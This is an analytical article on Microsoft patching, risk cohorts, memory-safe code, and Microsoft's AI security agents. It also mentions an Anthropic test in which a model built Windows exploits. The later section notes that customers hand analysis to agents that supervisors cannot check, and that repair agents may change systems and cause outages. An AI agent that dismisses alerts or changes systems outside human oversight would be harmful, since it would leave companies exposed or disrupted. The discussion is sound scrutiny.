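| Windows servers | More than a month |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | Can exceed ten weeks |
| Network appliances | Can exceed a year |

Servers probably take longer because a failed update on one can stop work for a whole company. Servers are also where an intruder can do the most damage.

Attackers need much less time. OKDIARIO describes an Anthropic test from June in which Mythos worked on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Within 17.8 hours it had produced eight complete attacks that gave full control of a machine, at about $2,000 each. These were laboratory attacks, of a kind that generally requires some access to the machine first. Anthropic compared the result with the guideline schedule for Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service. Under that schedule, most of a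 company's machines get an update in about seven days and a forced restart comes on day 11, so even a customer who follows it leaves attackers several days.

Some software makers have responded by releasing fixes more often. Adobe now does so twice a month, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), and SC Media reports that Google has moved to security updates every two weeks. Each batch is smaller, and finished fixes are released sooner. But customers have to test every batch, so those who already struggle with one round of tests a month may fall further behind.

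### Microsoft's help with updates

Microsoft can't remove the conflict between speed and caution, but several of its tools make it less severe.

Hotpatching installs a security fix without restarting Windows. Restarts are a major reason firms delay updates, since they interrupt employees and take servers out of service. Microsoft offers hotpatching for Windows 11 and Windows servers, and Punto Informatico describes it as part of Microsoft's answer to firms that take over a month to update.

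Autopatch installs updates in stages and monitors them for problems, so a faulty update needn't reach every machine. In November Microsoft put more of Autopatch's settings into a single policy, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches* (2026) explains. Administrators can have security updates approved automatically and delay them by up to 30 days. The service can also repair a PC that won't start. After two failed attempts, the PC enters a recovery mode, where it can download a fix if Microsoft has one and the administrator has approved it.

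Those settings still leave customers with the hard decision of how long to delay an update. Waiting 30 days lets a company see whether the update causes problems elsewhere, but it also gives attackers a month to exploit the flaws it fixes.

Known Issue Rollback undoes one faulty change in an update and leaves the rest in place. Without it, a company whose printers stopped working might have to remove the entire update and bring back hundreds of flaws. The tool is most useful when the faulty change isn't itself a security fix.

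Microsoft also releases a preview in the fourth week of most months so that customers can test changes about two weeks early. The preview contains new features and general improvements but no security fixes. Releasing those fixes to everyone early would also give attackers clues about the vulnerabilities. Microsoft tests the security fixes through its Security Update Validation Program, but most customers first see them on Patch Tuesday.

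### One question for 65 flaws

In October Microsoft proposed a way to reduce how much security teams have to read. A careful team would check whether each CVE matters on its company's network before deciding what to install first. With 1,413 CVEs, this would take weeks. Many of the checks are the same, so Microsoft sorted flaws into 15 "risk cohorts", groups of flaws that call for the same check of a customer's systems.

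iTnews (2026) uses the 65 flaws in remote-access software as an example. The relevant question is whether anyone on the internet can reach the company's remote desktop gateway, the server through which employees connect from outside. Without cohorts, an analyst might ask it 65 times. With them, the analyst asks once and applies the answer to the whole group.

If the company has no such gateway, the analyst can give all 65 flaws a low priority after a few minutes' work, but if it has one, the analyst still has to compare them individually. Microsoft says that severity varies within each cohort, and that customers should also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether an attack requires user action.

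The other cohorts range from 136 flaws in Windows file systems, storage and backup to 24 in directories and certificates, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). The 15 cohorts together contain 1,118 flaws, so about 300 of October's flaws fall outside them.

Cohorts also don't reduce how much a company has to install, because one Windows update contains hundreds of fixes and the company can't leave out the 65 it has judged unimportant. It can use the cohorts to decide which machines to update first and whether one can safely wait until the weekend. A small business that installs everything automatically gains nothing from them, and Microsoft says that for many customers the priority is still to install updates as soon as possible. Microsoft calls the cohorts provisional, has so far kept them out of its Security Update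 Guide, and has asked for comments. There is no evidence yet on how much time they save.

Sorting flaws is worth the effort because few lead to attacks. Microsoft counted about 2,000 exploited flaws among nearly 383,000 published since 1999, according to Cybernews. Attackers prefer certain kinds of flaws. Those that let someone run code on a server make up 37% of exploited flaws but only 20% of the total, while those that merely crash something make up 7% of exploited flaws and 16% of the total. The Microsoft study behind these figures, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), recommends ranking flaws by how likely exploitation is, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread.

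### Ruling out whole kinds of flaw

Weston thinks all of this effort, however well organised, leaves defenders in a losing position. He told ynet that most companies have a main business other than security, so they have tended to respond to threats only after hearing of them. Attackers are more flexible and have a built-in advantage, he said, and defenders can no longer keep relying on the same approach. In an August interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026), he similarly argued that faster patching is still reactive and leaves attackers some time. He also said that attackers have to succeed only once and have no compliance rules to follow.

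Weston would rather use the productivity that engineers gain from AI for "changing the physics", which means building software in which certain attacks can't work. He proposes two methods.

One is to use memory-safe programming languages. In older languages such as C and C++, which Microsoft used for much of Windows, nothing automatically stops a program from writing past the end of the memory it has set aside, or from using memory it has already given up. An attacker who can trigger such a mistake may be able to change data the program relies on and take control of the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks its rules for using memory, and the finished program checks the remaining cases as it runs. Programmers can bypass some of the rules in specially marked sections of code, so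 the protection isn't absolute.

The other method is formal verification, in which engineers describe a program's logic mathematically and prove that a particular kind of failure can't happen. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. But it covers only the property that the engineers chose to prove, so the program can still have other flaws.

The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Google's Android phone software. SiliconANGLE reports that memory errors made up about 75% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% by 2025. Google reported no memory-safety flaws in 5 million lines of new code written in safer languages.

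Memory errors' share of Android's flaws would also fall if other flaws became more common. Suppose there were 100 flaws in 2019, 75 of them memory errors. If the other 25 stayed constant, memory errors must have dropped to about six to make up less than 20%. If memory errors had stayed at 75, the other flaws would have had to grow from 25 to over 300. So memory errors almost certainly fell a great deal, unless Android's other flaws multiplied. The result for new code is more direct evidence, because it is a count of flaws rather than a percentage.

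Google is also a more independent source than Microsoft here, because although it has its own reasons to publicise a success, it has no reason to help Weston sell anything.

Two of Microsoft's recent flaws suggest a limit to how much this would help the company. In October attackers were exploiting a Windows Shell flaw that let a malicious file avoid the usual warning, because Windows mishandled commands hidden in its input. November's Outlook flaw was a failure to warn users before a risky action. Neither is a memory error, so Rust would not have prevented them. The .NET flaw that was public before October's fixes came from searching for a file in an unsafe place, even though most .NET programs already use memory-safe languages.

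Time is another limit. Android's improvement took six years, and it came before this year's surge in AI searches. AI keeps finding flaws in Microsoft's decades of older code. Using Rust only for new code would leave those flaws in place, so Microsoft would also have to replace the old code, which can introduce new mistakes. Weston hopes AI will make this practical. The idea is reasonable, but SiliconANGLE doesn't report how much of Windows Microsoft has converted or how long the rest would take.

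Memory-safe code is a good way to reduce the number of flaws in a few years' time, but it can't do much about the ones that need fixing by next month's Patch Tuesday.

### Red, blue and green agents

In the nearer term, Weston proposes giving defenders the same tools as attackers. Perception connects AI agents to Microsoft's existing security products. Red agents simulate attacks, blue agents investigate alerts (warnings of suspicious activity), and green agents make repairs.

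Weston says alerts take up most of the human effort in defence, and that fewer than half of Microsoft's customers can get through all their alerts each day, even with large teams. Green agents can change cloud settings, alter the software itself or write new rules for detecting an attack. He says these agents are perhaps the biggest change, since customers don't want a longer list of problems.

In a hypothetical example of the groups working together, a red agent discovers that a forgotten test account can reach the payroll system. A blue agent checks past alerts and finds that someone tried to log in to the account last week. A green agent then closes the account and writes a rule that reports any further login attempt. A person working alone might need a day to do this, and might never have looked at the test account.

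Weston insists that people must remain at the centre of decisions, and he compared the agents to a self-driving car that still needs someone to supervise it. Yet he also said that several early customers had handed over all their basic and mid-level analysis to agents, which he likened to outsourcing. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a supervisor who sees only the cases that agents pass on won't notice the ones they wrongly dismiss.

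That makes accuracy crucial. Weston's figure of 95% to 99% accuracy on past cases comes from comparing the agents' work with grades from neutral human experts. Kahan also asked how many false alarms the agents raise, but Weston gave no rate.

The missing rate matters because most alerts are harmless. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and ten of them are real attacks. An agent that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect expert 99% of the time but miss every attack. Microsoft's agents are surely better than that, but an agreement figure alone can't show it. A customer needs to know how many real attacks the agents miss and how many harmless alerts they treat as attacks. Even a good agent that disagreed with the experts on 1% of alerts would do so ten times a day at that company.

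Weston acknowledged that the agents would probably struggle with entirely new attacks. He added that a veteran analyst might notice different things, understand the wider context and take the investigation in another direction. He also said that models need further training, and more information at the time of use, to handle unusual systems missing from their training data.

This caveat matters more if, as Weston warns, attackers now build new tools for every target, because more attacks will then look new and scores on past cases will become a worse guide. However, the published attacks mostly used familiar methods, even where AI had written the code, so blue agents that focus on behaviour may cope better than the caveat implies.

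Green agents carry a risk that the others don't, because they change systems. Unlike a mistaken investigation, which wastes time, a mistaken repair can shut down a working system. Help Net Security calls an outage from a badly tested update a "self-induced threat", and the term could also apply to an outage caused by a green agent. Companies that test Microsoft's updates for days will presumably want to check an agent's changes too, which would slow repairs down.

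All the evidence for Perception comes from the company that sells it. No independent source has confirmed Weston's figures for accuracy and for unread alerts, or his account of the early customers. He also offered no measurement of whether customers with Perception suffer fewer or less serious break-ins, which is what matters most to a buyer.

### Who can afford it?

Kahan asked whether AI defence might become so expensive that only rich organisations could afford it. Weston said that avoiding a world of "haves" and "have-nots" was one of Microsoft's main concerns, and that there were good reasons to expect prices to fall.

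Prices for a given ability may well fall, but Microsoft charges for Perception by usage, so a company will pay twice as much if its price per investigation halves while its alerts quadruple. Red agents could add to the bill by finding more for green agents to repair. Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, told IT Brew in *From early cloud to new AI, Microsoft’s Hayete Gallot has handled hype* that AI which "consumes tokens without outcomes" isn't sustainable. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. Her answer for MDASH is to let customers choose their models so they can avoid "runaway costs". MDASH also gives some of its work to smaller models, which generally cost less to run.

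Cheaper AI won't solve every problem for a small organisation. A clinic with one part-time technician may be able to pay for an agent but have nobody to judge whether its proposed repair is safe. Weston also mentioned remote mining sites, where poor internet connections make the most powerful models hard to use. Microsoft is working on models that run on a laptop.

Microsoft's changes to its older products could add to the cost. According to Help Net Security, Windows Server 2028 will not include WSUS, a tool companies use to distribute updates from their own servers. Microsoft recommends newer services such as Intune, which it sells by subscription.

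Organisations that can't afford agents have the most to gain from the other half of Weston's plan, in which Microsoft finds flaws before release or writes components so that the flaws can't occur. The clinic then gets the same protection as a bank without having to buy an agent, read about risk cohorts or test an emergency patch. Microsoft bears most of the expense, which may be one reason why building safer software has taken so long.
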